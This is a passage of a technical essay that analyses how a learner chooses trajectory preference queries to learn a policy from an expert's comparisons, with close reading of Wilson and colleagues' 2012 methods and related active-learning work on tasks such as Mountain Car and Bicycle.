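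For the car, though, the learner could list the pushes directly instead of going through policies. A fine grid of 100 × 100 start states, with all 523,776 pairs of runs from each, contains about 5.2 billion queries. At a million per second, listing them takes less than an hour and a half. That rate is optimistic, because scoring a query properly means simulating many candidate policies, but the task is clearly not hopeless. So "high dimensional" fairly describes the 2012 query space for the bicycle, where a single start state allows about 10⁴¹⁹ pairs of runs, but is somewhat exaggerated for the car. Most of the query space's size comes from long runs and a large choice of actions.

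Many of those billions of queries would also give the learner the same information. Moving the start state from −0.600 to −0.601 produces a new query but hardly changes any candidate policy's prediction of the answer. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, makes this precise for learning from yes-or-no questions. He separates the query space from the hypothesis space and divides the queries into cells within which each hypothesis's answer is constant. The learner then only has to choose a cell. With finitely many hypotheses there are finitely many cells, even if the query space is continuous. There can still be many cells, since their number grows like N^d if each of N hypotheses splits a d-dimensional query space along a flat boundary. For TPQs the boundaries between cells are not sharp, because the response model predicts probabilities that change gradually from one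 query to the next.

### How much one answer can tell

A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Identifying one of N candidates therefore takes at least log₂ N answers, which Nowak uses as the standard for judging query strategies. If each of 12 parameters has ten possible settings, there are 10¹² candidates, and the minimum is about 40 answers. With 100 parameters, the minimum is about 332.

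These figures assume an expert who never errs. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, treats the corresponding problem of a disk drive that flips a fraction f of the bits written to it. The uncertainty that the errors add is

H₂(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))

which is 0.47 bits for f = 0.1. What gets through is the information put in minus the loss, as LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* explains. An expert who is right 90% of the time can therefore supply at most about 0.53 bits per answer. An error rate of one in ten costs nearly half the information, because the learner does not know which answers are the wrong ones.

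| Parameters, with ten settings each | Bits needed | Minimum answers if 90% are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (Acrobot) | 40 | about 75 |
| 16 (Mountain Car) | 53 | about 100 |
| 100 (Bicycle) | 332 | about 626 |

The table treats all settings as equally plausible at the start. A prior that already favours some of them lowers the numbers.

Repeating a question is a poor way to deal with errors. MacKay shows that sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces an error rate of 10% to about 3%, but triples the number of bits sent. Three answers to one TPQ would supply at most 0.86 bits about that comparison, whereas answers to three different queries could supply up to 1.59. Nowak also analyses repeated questions and gets a better guarantee from a method that asks each question once and reweights all the hypotheses after every answer. The 2012 posterior does the same kind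 of reweighting.

Few queries reach even these limits. An answer carries a full bit only if the learner considers both replies equally likely beforehand and the expert is certain to be right. If the learner is already 90% sure which trajectory is closer to the target, a perfect expert's answer carries 0.47 bits, and an answer from an expert who is right 90% of the time carries only 0.21. If the two trajectories look the same to the expert, the answer is a guess and carries no information.

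The size of the query space doesn't appear in this calculation. The minimum number of answers depends on how many policies the learner has to tell apart and on how reliable the expert is. A space with 3,604 dimensions is hard for the computer to search, but that does not by itself mean the expert must answer more questions. That would follow only if informative queries were so rare that a learner drawing queries at random seldom found one. The 2012 paper moves quickly from the size of the space to the difficulty of selecting queries, but the benefit of careful selection depends mostly on how rare informative queries are.

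### Policies that behave alike

On Acrobot, Wilson and colleagues' learner needed only 25 randomly chosen queries to find the target policy. Twenty-five answers can single out one of at most 2²⁵ candidates, or about 34 million. The 40 bits in the table correspond to a grid of ten settings for each of 12 parameters, which has 30,000 times as many candidates, so the learner cannot have determined the parameters that precisely. It didn't need to, because the experiment measured the total reward that the learned policy earned, not how close its parameters were to the target's.

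Two policies are *behaviourally equivalent* if, from every start state, they produce each trajectory with the same probability. No TPQ can distinguish such policies, and the expert has no reason to care which one the learner picks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a similar idea for reward functions. Two reward functions are equivalent if they lead to the same best policies in every task, which happens exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. The paper argues that a learner only has to identify the right equivalence class, since any reward function in it generalises perfectly to new tasks.

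The redundancy in the 2012 policies' weights is the same type of equivalence. Discounting it leaves 8 effective parameters out of 12 for Acrobot, 8 out of 16 for the car and 80 out of 100 for the bicycle. If each effective parameter has ten possible settings, specifying a policy takes about 27 bits for Acrobot and 266 for the bicycle. Even without errors, 25 answers provide fewer bits than Acrobot needs.

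The rest of the explanation has to come from policies that are nearly equivalent. If the car is at x = −0.6 with v = −0.02, adding 1 to the weight that links velocity with pushing left lowers the odds of pushing left by only 2%, because the weight is multiplied by the velocity. This is a large change to the weight by the standards of the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1.4. Yet a policy that was undecided before would now push left with probability 0.495, a difference nobody could see in ten steps. A designer could make the weight matter more by rescaling the velocity. Large weights can hide differences too. If a policy already pushes left with probability 0.993, doubling all its weights raises this to 0.99995. If those probabilities held for ten steps, the original and doubled policies would produce the same unbroken leftward run 93% and nearly 100% of the time, respectively.

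In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) tested how far this redundancy goes. They generated between 10,000 and 100,000 policies with random weights for a version of Mountain Car with adjustable engine force, and kept the tenth that acted most differently from the others. They then trained a network to compress each policy into one, two or three numbers and rebuild a policy from them. The rebuilt policy had to act like the original, but its weights could be completely different.

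The most extreme compression, 121,801 to 1, reduced the largest policies to a single number. That number was enough to recover the original policies' full performance at reaching the flag, 68% to 79% of it on a task that rewarded speed, and 39% to 78% on one that rewarded height. Three numbers raised recovery to about 100% for speed and between 57% and 87% for height. Tenedini and colleagues attribute the weaker results on height to the training set, which contained few policies that were good at it. More complicated bodies needed more numbers. A simulated running robot recovered only about half of the original performance at backflips with five numbers but exceeded it with sixteen, although the uncertainty was wide.

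If two numbers with ten settings each covered every behaviour that mattered for the car, there would be only 100 behaviours to tell apart, and seven perfect answers could be enough. This figure does not carry over directly to the 2012 policies, which choose at random between two fixed pushes, but it shows how misleading a count of parameters can be. The Bayesian learner also benefits from equivalence between policies without having to detect it, because the probabilities of equivalent policies rise and fall together in the posterior.

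It is less safe to treat two policies as equivalent when they are only nearly so. Tenedini and colleagues judged similarity by the actions that two policies take in sampled states. In a follow-up, *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) agree that very different weights often produce identical behaviour, but warn that small differences in action can add up to completely different trajectories. The known bound on how much the states visited by two policies can differ grows in proportion to the length of the run. They report that the action-based method failed on harder tasks, such as a one-legged hopping robot, and they instead compare the states that policies visit over a whole run.

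Two bicycle policies may look the same in a short query of 300 steps, even if only one stays upright for 30,000. Each answer would then give the learner little information about which policy is better, although the expert cares about exactly that difference. The learner could start its queries in states where the two policies differ most, or use longer runs, which take the expert longer to watch.

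A learner can also make the opposite mistake and ask about differences that are visible but unimportant. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) describes this problem for learners that fit a reward function. The standard rule picks the query expected to most reduce uncertainty about the parameters, so it gives a parameter that affects only a few trajectories the same importance as one that affects nearly all of them. The paper's alternative lets the designer define when two reward functions agree, for instance when they rank trajectories in the same order, and picks queries that bring the remaining candidates into agreement. In the paper's experiments, it did up to 85% better than the standard rule at learning rewards that carried over to a new setting. A policy learner could make the same mistake if it kept asking about states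 that the target policy never reaches.

Redundancy therefore reduces the number of answers a learner needs, but it also makes many queries useless. Wilson and colleagues describe "plateaus" in the policy space, where different parameters produce nearly identical behaviour, and blame them for the weak random queries on Mountain Car and the pole-balancing task. Tenedini and colleagues also note that policies with random weights tend to act alike and often explore very little. When a learner draws two policies from the same plateau and runs them from the same start state, the expert sees two nearly identical runs and can do little better than guess.

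## Why is there no natural distribution of queries?

In ordinary supervised learning, examples come from the setting in which the model will be used. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a program that learns to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey, using 2,000 messages from Usenet discussion groups. The learner can train on some of the posts and be tested on others. If D is the distribution of posts, f the correct labelling and h the learned one, the program's error is

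error(h) = P( h(x) ≠ f(x) ), for x drawn from D

After 30 labels, a learner that chose which posts to have labelled classified 81% correctly, compared with 73% for one whose posts were chosen at random. The comparison is fair because both accuracies are measured on the same distribution, D.

Trajectory preference queries (TPQs) have no natural distribution because the pairs they compare don't occur naturally. A car running a learned policy produces one trajectory at a time, never two ten-step runs from the same state. Wilson and colleagues conclude that "active selection of TPQs is essential". That conclusion needs a further argument, because an active learner also has to get its candidate queries from somewhere.

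Part of this problem also arises with the simpler queries of active imitation learning, in which the learner shows the expert a single state and asks which action to take there. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, point out that standard active learning methods need a distribution of unlabelled examples, which here are states. The obvious one is the distribution of states that the expert's policy visits, but the learner doesn't know that policy. For pairs of trajectories, it isn't clear that a suitable distribution even exists. Some systems get their start states from outside, as a language model does from its users' prompts, but the two continuations still have to be chosen.

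### Where could the start states come from?

Queries could start from the task's own distribution of initial states, P₀. In the Farama version of Mountain Car, the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. If it starts at −0.5, ten steps of pushing one way can take it only to about −0.56 or −0.46, at a speed of at most about 0.01. The expert would therefore never see the car high on a slope or moving fast. An expert with the rocking strategy in mind would also have little reason to prefer either run, since both are proper ways to begin. Initial states are more useful for balancing tasks, where the skill lies in staying close to the start.

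One candidate is the distribution of states the target policy visits, which would include the upper slopes and the fast passes through the valley. To sample one of these states in imitation learning, the learner has to ask the expert for an action at every step on the way there. On a bicycle task of 1,000 steps, reaching a state from a random moment takes about 500 questions. The expert in a TPQ may be unable to demonstrate the task, so the learner could sample these states only after learning the policy.

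States from the expert's path would not be ideal queries even if they were easy to collect. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) included a baseline that followed the expert's path and asked about every state on it. On a pole-balancing task, the baseline needed about 100 questions to get close to the best performance, while the paper's own method needed 30 to 35. The baseline needed more because the learner gained nothing new from many of the states on the path. The expert's path also leaves out recoveries from mistakes. A good rider seldom leans far, but a learner that makes small mistakes will soon lean far and reach states that its training never covered.

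The learner can ask about states that it visits itself, which it can sample without the expert by running its current policy in the simulator. In RAIL, the method that Judah and colleagues propose, the learner asks in each round about states that the previous round's policy visits, then fits a new policy. The learner and the expert share the same initial states, so after one round they should agree on the first action. The learner's second states will then resemble the expert's, and after t rounds the first t steps should roughly match. The guarantee is weaker than for training on the expert's own states. If each round's policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the previous policy's states, the final policy may lose up to εT³ of the expert's total reward over T steps, rather than εT².

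But this distribution changes as the learner improves, and it is poor at the beginning. When Judah and colleagues asked 100 questions per round on the bicycle task, the first 100 were about states reached by policies that crashed early, and performance fell. When they asked one question per round and kept all earlier answers, the learner matched the expert after just over 50 questions. Their simulator may have exaggerated the problem, because a bicycle that fell early stayed down and filled the rest of the run with useless states.

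Later work on learning rewards from comparisons also favours queries about states the learner itself visits. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares queries about the current policy's recent behaviour with queries drawn from the learner's whole store of past experience. Taking even 20% of the queries from the whole store made learning less efficient. But a learner can get stuck in a region where it learns little. If none of its policies rock the car, the car stays near the valley floor and no query covers the upper slopes.

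A designer can draw states uniformly from the state space by setting limits on each variable and sampling evenly between them. For Mountain Car, this means a position from −1.2 to 0.6 and a velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Some of these states cannot occur in a normal attempt. For example, a car at −1.15 moving right at 0.07 would have been beyond the left-hand wall one step earlier. A rough energy calculation suggests that at least a fifth of the states within the limits are unreachable.

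Sampling start states uniformly is not neutral either, because the result depends on the variable sampled, and nothing in the task favours velocity over kinetic energy. Half of the start states have a speed above 0.035 if the designer samples evenly in velocity, but above about 0.05 if the designer samples evenly in kinetic energy.

A worse problem in balancing tasks is that some states are beyond recovery. Once a bicycle can no longer be kept upright, every policy leads to a crash and the expert's answer is of no use. Judah and colleagues tested two learners that drew bicycle states uniformly, and found that almost all their queries were about bicycles that had fallen or were certain to fall. One of the two was an active learner, which chose the states where its candidate policies disagreed most. Its poor results show that active selection does not make up for drawing states from a bad distribution.

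In the strategy game Wargus, Judah and colleagues could not run the uniform learners at all, because it was hard to define which battle situations were feasible. In a simulated driving task, the active learner that used uniform draws did about as well as their own method, because nearly any traffic situation was worth asking about. The harm from a crude distribution therefore depends on how much of the state space is not worth asking about.

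### Where could the two trajectories come from?

Once the start state is chosen, the learner still needs two runs. The simplest way to get them is to draw two policies from the prior and run each for K steps.

These runs will often look alike to the expert. Consider the mid-swing state at x = −0.6 and v = −0.02, with position and velocity rescaled to run from −1 to 1 (an assumption, as Wilson and colleagues don't give their scaling). With their prior variance of 2, about two thirds of policies push left with a probability between 0.28 and 0.72, so most are closer to choosing at random than to always pushing the same way. After ten steps, two such runs typically end about 0.04 apart, or 2% of the length of the track.

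Hardly any of these policies rock the car back and forth. At this position and speed, only about one in a hundred would push in the direction the car is moving at least three times out of four, whichever way it is moving. The learner can still find out from pairs drawn from the prior which push is better in a given state, but the expert seldom sees anything like the target behaviour in them.

The variance of 2 strongly affects the queries, but nothing about the car requires that value. With this variance, about 2% of policies push one way at least nine times out of ten in the same mid-swing state. With a variance of 200, about 82% would. The runs would then be much easier to tell apart, though still mostly bad driving. The prior describes which weights are plausible, and nobody designed it to produce good questions.

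Choosing the pushes directly doesn't help. If all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes are equally likely, two thirds of them contain four, five or six pushes to the left, so the pushes mostly cancel out. Ten leftward pushes in a row, which the rocking strategy requires, would appear in only about one pair in 500.

The learner could instead draw policies from its posterior, so that the pairs reflect what it has learned from the answers, but this is already a form of active selection.

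### The designer's distribution

Wilson and colleagues assumed that a designer supplies a distribution of start states, P̂₀, that are feasible and potentially relevant to the target policy. P̂₀ is separate from P₀, the distribution of states in which attempts begin. In its simplest form, P̂₀ is uniform within set limits. A more informed designer can leave out unimportant regions, such as states in which the bicycle has already crashed.

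This can require a lot of knowledge. The simulator counts a lean of more than π/15, or 12 degrees, as a fall, but it is harder to know which smaller leans are already unrecoverable, because that depends on how fast the bicycle is tipping, the handlebars and what a skilled rider could still do. Wilson and colleagues report that most bicycle configurations lead to a spiral from which no policy can recover, and they drew start states only from close to balance. The designer had therefore told the learner where riding skill matters before the first query. An expert who can recognise good riding might be able to supply that information too, but the query count doesn't include this additional help.

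P̂₀ is only a partial substitute for a natural distribution, since it says nothing about the two trajectories. Combined with the prior, however, it does give a complete distribution over queries:

q(s, ξ₁, ξ₂) = P̂₀(s) · P(ξ₁ | s) · P(ξ₂ | s), where P(ξ | s) = ∫ P(ξ | θ, s) P(θ) dθ

One way to generate a random TPQ is to draw a start state from P̂₀, draw two policies independently from the prior, and run both from that state. The 2012 experiments used this as their random baseline. A distribution over TPQs is therefore easy to construct, but there is no reason to treat this one, or any other, as the correct one. A different prior or P̂₀ would give a different random baseline, which could do much better or worse.

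The two active methods in the 2012 paper also drew their start states from P̂₀. This weakens the argument that active selection is essential because queries have no natural distribution. Without a natural distribution, someone has to design a source of queries, whether or not the learner then selects among them. Active selection is worth the effort if that source contains many useless queries and the selection rule can filter them out. If the designer has already removed most of them, random draws may be good enough.

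Leaving the choice entirely to a selection rule has its own risks. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) tested rules for choosing the start state of a demonstration in a simulated grid of 36 squares. One square is a "jail" that cannot be left. All five actions there have the same result, so the expert picks among them at random. An earlier rule by Kweon and co-workers selects start states from which the expert's actions are hardest to predict, and in jail they are as unpredictable as possible at every step. The rule therefore chose the jail every time, and the demonstrations provided no information. Uniform random draws would have chosen the jail only about once in 36 demonstrations. A rule based on expected information gain avoided this problem because it counts only uncertainty that a demonstration could reduce.

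### Pools, streams and constructed queries

Settles distinguishes three ways for an active learner to get its questions. With a *pool*, the learner scores a large collection of unlabelled examples and asks about the highest-scoring ones. With a *stream*, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to ask about each one. In *query synthesis*, the learner constructs its own examples.

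When a learner picks baseball posts from a real pool or stream, any post it picks will be readable because a person wrote it. If it synthesizes its own examples instead, they may be things that never occur and that people struggle to judge. Synthesis works better when the answers don't come from people. For example, Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and carried out yeast experiments itself, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated experiments.

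TPQs do not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Of the two active methods of 2012, one checks candidates in turn until it finds a good enough one, as if from a stream, and the other takes the best of a batch, as if from a pool. But in both, the learner makes the candidates itself by running policies in a simulator, so nothing outside the method ensures that they are sensible. The simulator guarantees that each run obeys the task's physics once it has started, but not that the start state could arise or that either run is worth watching.

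A learner could instead choose its comparisons from a fixed pool of recorded runs, but Ijju notes that it would then depend heavily on what the pool contains. If no recorded car ever rocked, the learner could not show that behaviour to the expert. Recorded runs also rarely share a start state, so the pool would contain few proper TPQs.

### What would count as a test?

In the baseball example, anyone can measure progress by setting some posts aside and checking the learner's labels on them. The equivalent here would be to set aside some queries and check how often the learner predicts the expert's answer, but the result would depend on which queries were chosen.

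Suppose learner A always predicts the answer correctly when the car starts moving left, but only guesses when it starts moving right. Learner B is right 80% of the time in both cases, so it scores 80% on any mix of the two. A scores 95% if 90% of the test queries start with the car moving left, but 75% if the test is evenly split. To say which learner is better, someone has to decide how often each kind of query should appear, because there is no natural distribution to use.

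The difficulty of the pairs matters just as much. The modelled expert errs more often on close pairs, so with σ = 1, a learner that knew the target policy exactly would predict only 69% of the answers if the two distances always differed by 0.5, but 98% if they always differed by 2. A score of 69% could therefore come from a learner with perfect knowledge tested on hard pairs or from one with poor knowledge tested on easy pairs.

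Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the return of the learned policy, meaning the total reward it can be expected to earn in an attempt:

V(θ) = E[ R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_T) ], with s₀ drawn from P₀ and actions from policy θ

All the distributions in this formula come from the task and the policy. P₀ is the distribution of states where attempts begin, and running the policy determines which states follow and how often. Errors in states that the policy never reaches don't affect the return. The return also doesn't depend on how the learner chose its queries, so it is a fair measure for comparing active and random selection.

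It also reveals errors that a high prediction score could hide. Judah and colleagues cite a worst-case result by Ross and Bagnell for policies that imitate an expert. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, it can lose up to εT² in total reward over T steps. For T = 1,000 and one wrong action in a thousand, the limit is 1,000, which is all the reward available. For example, one bad turn of the handlebars early on can leave a bicycle on the ground for the rest of the attempt.

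Another option is to measure how much uncertainty remains in the posterior, but a learner can be uncertain about things that don't affect its behaviour. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a learner that already knows which of two actions is better in some state. Further questions could establish how much better, but wouldn't change its choice. They therefore treat learning the reward and learning a good policy as separate goals, with different rules for choosing questions.

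Return is a suitable measure in the 2012 experiments because the target policies were close to optimal for each task's reward. It would be misleading if the expert wanted a gentle ride, for example, because a policy could earn the maximum return for speed without being gentle. Measuring return also requires a reward function, which the designer in a real application may not have. The nearest substitute would be to show the expert complete attempts by the learned policy, started from P₀, and ask whether it behaves as they wanted.

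## How did the first method choose its queries, and what did that save?

Wilson and colleagues tested two ways of choosing trajectory preference queries (TPQs). In *query by disagreement*, the learner looks for a start state from which two plausible policies behave very differently, and shows the expert a run of each. In *expected belief change*, it generates a batch of possible queries and asks the one whose answer is likely to move the posterior most. On Mountain Car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change helped the learner as much as more than 500 random ones. On two of the other three tasks, the choice of method made little difference.

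### Query by disagreement

This method adapts *query by committee*, an older way of training classifiers in which the learner receives unlabelled examples one at a time from a given distribution. For each example, the learner draws two classifiers from its posterior and queries the label only if their predictions differ. Wilson and colleagues note that this simple approach often works well and has theoretical guarantees, though they do not extend the guarantees to trajectories.

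For TPQs, the procedure is:

1. Draw a start state s from P̂₀, the designer's distribution of start states.
2. Draw two policies, θᵢ and θⱼ, from the posterior.
3. Run each policy several times from s for K steps, and average the distances between the runs of one policy and the runs of the other. This estimates the disagreement g = E[ f(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) ].
4. If g exceeds a threshold t, run each policy from s and show the expert the two runs. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
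5. If no start state passes after a set number of attempts, use the state and pair of policies with the largest g.

After the expert answers, the learner updates its posterior and starts again. Wirth and colleagues point out that it can only learn from trajectories the expert has evaluated, and discards the rest.

Wilson and colleagues set the threshold so that Φ(t/σ) = 0.95, which gives t ≈ 1.645 when σ = 1. They don't explain the choice, but a possible reason follows from the response model. Suppose both policies are deterministic. If θᵢ is the target, its own run is at distance 0 from the target and the other run is at distance g, so the expert prefers θᵢ's run with probability Φ(g/σ), which is 95% at the threshold. The same is true of θⱼ's run if θⱼ is the target. One answer therefore changes the odds between the two policies by a factor of 19. If g were 0.5, the factor would be 2.2.

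Both policies come from the posterior, so both are plausible given the expert's earlier answers. An answer that makes one of them much less plausible therefore provides new information. The two runs also tend to look different, which makes them easier for the expert to compare.

### When disagreement is only noise

In query by committee, the two classifiers disagree about the label the learner will ask for. The equivalent for TPQs would be two policies that predict different answers to the same query. Query by disagreement instead checks whether the two policies produce different runs. The two checks are equivalent for policies without randomness, but the 2012 policies choose their actions at random, so the checks may give different results.

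If the learner happens to draw the same policy twice, and that policy pushes the car left or right with equal probability, no answer can separate the two copies. Yet g is about 10, six times the threshold, because with the pushes coded as −1 and +1, two runs differ by 2 at half of the ten steps on average.

The response model shows how much of g is real. Let sᵢ be the average distance between two runs of the same policy θᵢ. If θᵢ is the target, θⱼ's run is at distance g from it on average, and θᵢ's own run is at distance sᵢ. The average lead of θᵢ's run in the expert's eyes is therefore

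g − sᵢ

and not g. The table gives this lead for four pairs of policies over ten steps. Each policy pushes left with a fixed probability, and the small differences in position and velocity are left out.

| Chance of pushing left | Disagreement g | If the first policy is the target | If the second policy is the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10.0 | no preference | no preference |
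| 0.7 and 0.3 | 11.6 | first run leads by 3.2 | second run leads by 3.2 |
| 0.7 and 0.99 | 6.1 | second run leads by 2.3 | second run leads by 5.7 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 19.6 | first run leads by 19.2 | second run leads by 19.2 |

In the third row, the policies differ, but the query still fails. If the target pushes left 70% of the time, the run with the smallest average distance to it is an unbroken series of left pushes, because each left push matches the target's choice seven times in ten. An expert with that target would usually prefer the other policy's steady run to a run of their own policy. An expert with the second target would prefer the steady run too, so the answer gives almost no evidence about which target is right.

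These failures waste questions but do not mislead the learner about the target. The response model depends only on the two runs shown, whichever policies produced them, so an uninformative answer leaves the posterior roughly unchanged. The learner could avoid most of the waste by computing g − sᵢ and g − sⱼ and asking only if both are clearly positive. This needs no extra simulation, since step 3 already produces several runs of each policy.

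Whether a pair passes the threshold also depends on the units. With pushes coded as ±1, the measured disagreement between a policy and an exact copy of itself exceeds 1.645 if the policy pushes left between about 4% and 96% of the time. If the pushes are coded as accelerations of ±0.001 and the state is not rescaled, even two opposite policies reach only about 0.46 in ten steps, so no pair would pass and the learner would always end up in step 5.

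For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues do specify the coding, with handlebar torque set to −1, 0 or 1. If the distance uses those values, a single step with opposite torques adds 2, which is enough to exceed the threshold, and a query lasts 300 steps. Nearly every pair of random policies would then pass, so the threshold probably filtered out very little on that task.

### Expected belief change

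With expected belief change, the learner compares many possible queries before it asks one. It produces each candidate by drawing a start state from P̂₀, drawing two policies from the posterior and running them for K steps. It then asks how different the posterior would be after the expert's answer. Wilson and colleagues measure this with the *variational distance*, which adds up the change in probability over all policies:

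V = ∫ | P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, new answer) | dθ

Because the answer isn't known yet, the learner calculates V for both possible answers and weights each value by the estimated probability of that answer. The result is the query's score.

An example with four equally plausible policies shows what the score measures. Suppose they give the first trajectory a 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 chance of winning. The overall prediction is the average, 0.5. If the expert prefers the first trajectory, Bayes' rule multiplies each policy's probability of 0.25 by its prediction and divides by 0.5:

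| Policy | Predicted chance that the first trajectory wins | Probability before | Probability after "first" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.475 | +0.225 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.450 | +0.200 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.050 | −0.200 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.025 | −0.225 |

The absolute changes add up to 0.85. The other answer would produce the same changes in the opposite direction, so the expected total is also 0.85. This total counts the moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the share of the learner's belief that moves is half of it, 0.425.

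### A simpler formula for the score

The score reduces to something much easier to compute. Write p(θ) for the probability that an expert with target θ prefers the first trajectory, and p̄ for the average of p(θ) over the posterior. After the answer "first", policy θ has probability P(θ | D) · p(θ)/p̄, so the variational distance is

V₁ = ∫ P(θ | D) · | 1 − p(θ)/p̄ | dθ

The learner expects this answer with probability p̄. Multiplying V₁ by p̄ cancels the fraction:

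p̄ · V₁ = ∫ P(θ | D) · | p̄ − p(θ) | dθ

For the answer "second", 1 − p(θ) takes the place of p(θ), and 1 − p̄ takes the place of p̄. The ones cancel inside the bars, which leaves the same integral. Adding the two gives

score = 2 · E| p(θ) − p̄ |

where the average runs over the posterior. The score is thus twice the average gap between what the individual policies predict and what they predict together. In the example, the gaps are 0.45, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.45. They average 0.425, and the score is 0.85 as before.

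| Predictions of four policies | Overall prediction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.55, 0.45, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first and fourth rows have the same overall prediction, so the answer is equally uncertain in both. In the first, the uncertainty arises because the candidate policies predict different answers, so the expert's answer will favour some over others. In the fourth, every candidate predicts that the expert will guess, so the answer can't favour any of them. In the last row, the candidates all predict the same answer, and getting it would change nothing. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when half the candidates predict one answer with certainty and half predict the other with certainty.

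This also handles the cases where query by disagreement goes wrong. Two copies of the coin-tossing policy always make the same prediction, and the policies that push left 70% and 99% of the time usually make nearly the same one. When those are the only policies under consideration, the queries therefore score close to zero.

Wilson and colleagues don't give this simplification. They average | 1 − (z₁/z₂) · P(answer | θ) | over sampled policies, where z₁ and z₂ are the totals that turn the old and new posteriors into probabilities. They estimate the ratio z₁/z₂ with policies drawn from the prior, to avoid further sampling from the posterior. This extra estimate is unnecessary because z₂/z₁ is the overall probability of the answer, p̄ or 1 − p̄, which the learner already has from its existing posterior samples.

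Sampling from the prior could also make the scores less accurate. After many answers, only a small fraction of prior policies still fit the data. If that fraction is one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 prior policies has a 37% chance of containing none that fit. The estimated ratio would then depend on policies the learner has nearly ruled out.

The learner still has to estimate the simplified formula's value by simulation, and noise in the predictions inflates it. Suppose four policies all have a true prediction of 0.5, but the learner estimates 0.4, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.55 from a few simulated runs. The query then scores 0.15 when it should score 0. Picking the highest score from a large batch makes the inflation worse, because it favours candidates with large errors.

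### Belief change and information

An older method scores an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, usually in bits. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions as extra code length and can change if the two are swapped. Wilson and colleagues preferred the variational distance because it is symmetric and compares probabilities directly.

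The two scores usually rank similar queries highly, but their rankings can differ. Suppose there are eight equally plausible policies and two possible queries. For query A, four policies give the first trajectory a 75% chance of winning and the other four give it 25%. For query B, one policy gives the first trajectory a nearly 100% chance of winning and the other seven give it nearly 0%.

| | Expected belief change | Expected information |
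| --- | --- | --- |
| Query A | 0.50 | 0.19 bits |
| Query B | 0.44 | 0.54 bits |

Expected belief change picks query A, whose answer shifts a lot of probability but only changes the odds between the two groups of candidates by a factor of three. Query B has a one in eight chance of identifying the target and otherwise eliminates one candidate. B seems better for a learner trying to find the target in as few questions as possible.

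Researchers still use symmetric distances of this kind. *Beyond Expected Information Gain* (2026) scores experiments by the expected discrepancy between prior and posterior. One of its options is the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the probability has to move. The Wasserstein distance would not obviously help with the 2012 policies, because two sets of weights can be far apart and still produce identical driving.

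### Four tasks and a simulated expert

The experiments covered Acrobot, Mountain Car, Cart-Pole and Bicycle. In Cart-Pole, a pole stands on a movable cart, and the policy changes the cart's velocity to keep the pole upright and the cart near the middle. An attempt ends if the pole falls or the cart leaves its permitted range.

Each task had a hand-designed target policy, and the simulated expert drew its answers from the response model, so it occasionally made errors. This favoured the learner, because the expert judged by the same kind of distance and noise that the learner assumed.

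Wilson and colleagues compared both active methods with the random baseline, which used the same start-state distribution but drew its policies from the prior. All three methods learned from the answers in the same way. The researchers plotted the return of the learner's most probable sampled policy against the number of queries.

| Task | Policy parameters | Steps per run, K | Active selection compared with random |
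| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | slightly better; 25 random queries were enough |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 10 | 50 queries by expected belief change matched more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-Pole | 12 | 10 or 20 | much better; the text gives no number |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | hard to tell apart |

The 2012 paper is inconsistent about Cart-Pole's K and about how many times each experiment was repeated. The curves are averages over 20 runs of learning according to the text, but 50 according to the figure caption. Neither discrepancy could explain a tenfold difference on Mountain Car. The number of runs matters more for small differences, because the standard error is more than a third smaller with 50 runs than with 20, and the text gives no margins of error. One such difference is the "slight advantage" that Wilson and colleagues report for expected belief change over query by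 disagreement on every task except Bicycle.

*Programming by Feedback*, a later paper by a rival group (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), supplies some of the missing numbers. It reports that the 2012 method needed about 15 queries to keep the pole balanced for more than 1,400 steps, and about 20 to balance the bicycle. It doesn't specify which selection method these counts refer to, although on the bicycle it would hardly matter. The rival group's own learner needed 2 comparisons for a version of Cart-Pole and 15 for the bicycle.

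These figures are hard to compare because the queries were so different. In *Programming by Feedback*, each Cart-Pole demonstration lasted 3,000 steps, and the simulated user preferred, with some noise, whichever one kept the pole up longer. Fifteen of the queries used in 2012 contain at most 600 steps combined. The short queries gave the expert less to watch, but Akrour and colleagues object that they relied on more prior knowledge, since someone had to make sure the short sequences were interesting.

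### Why the gains were so uneven

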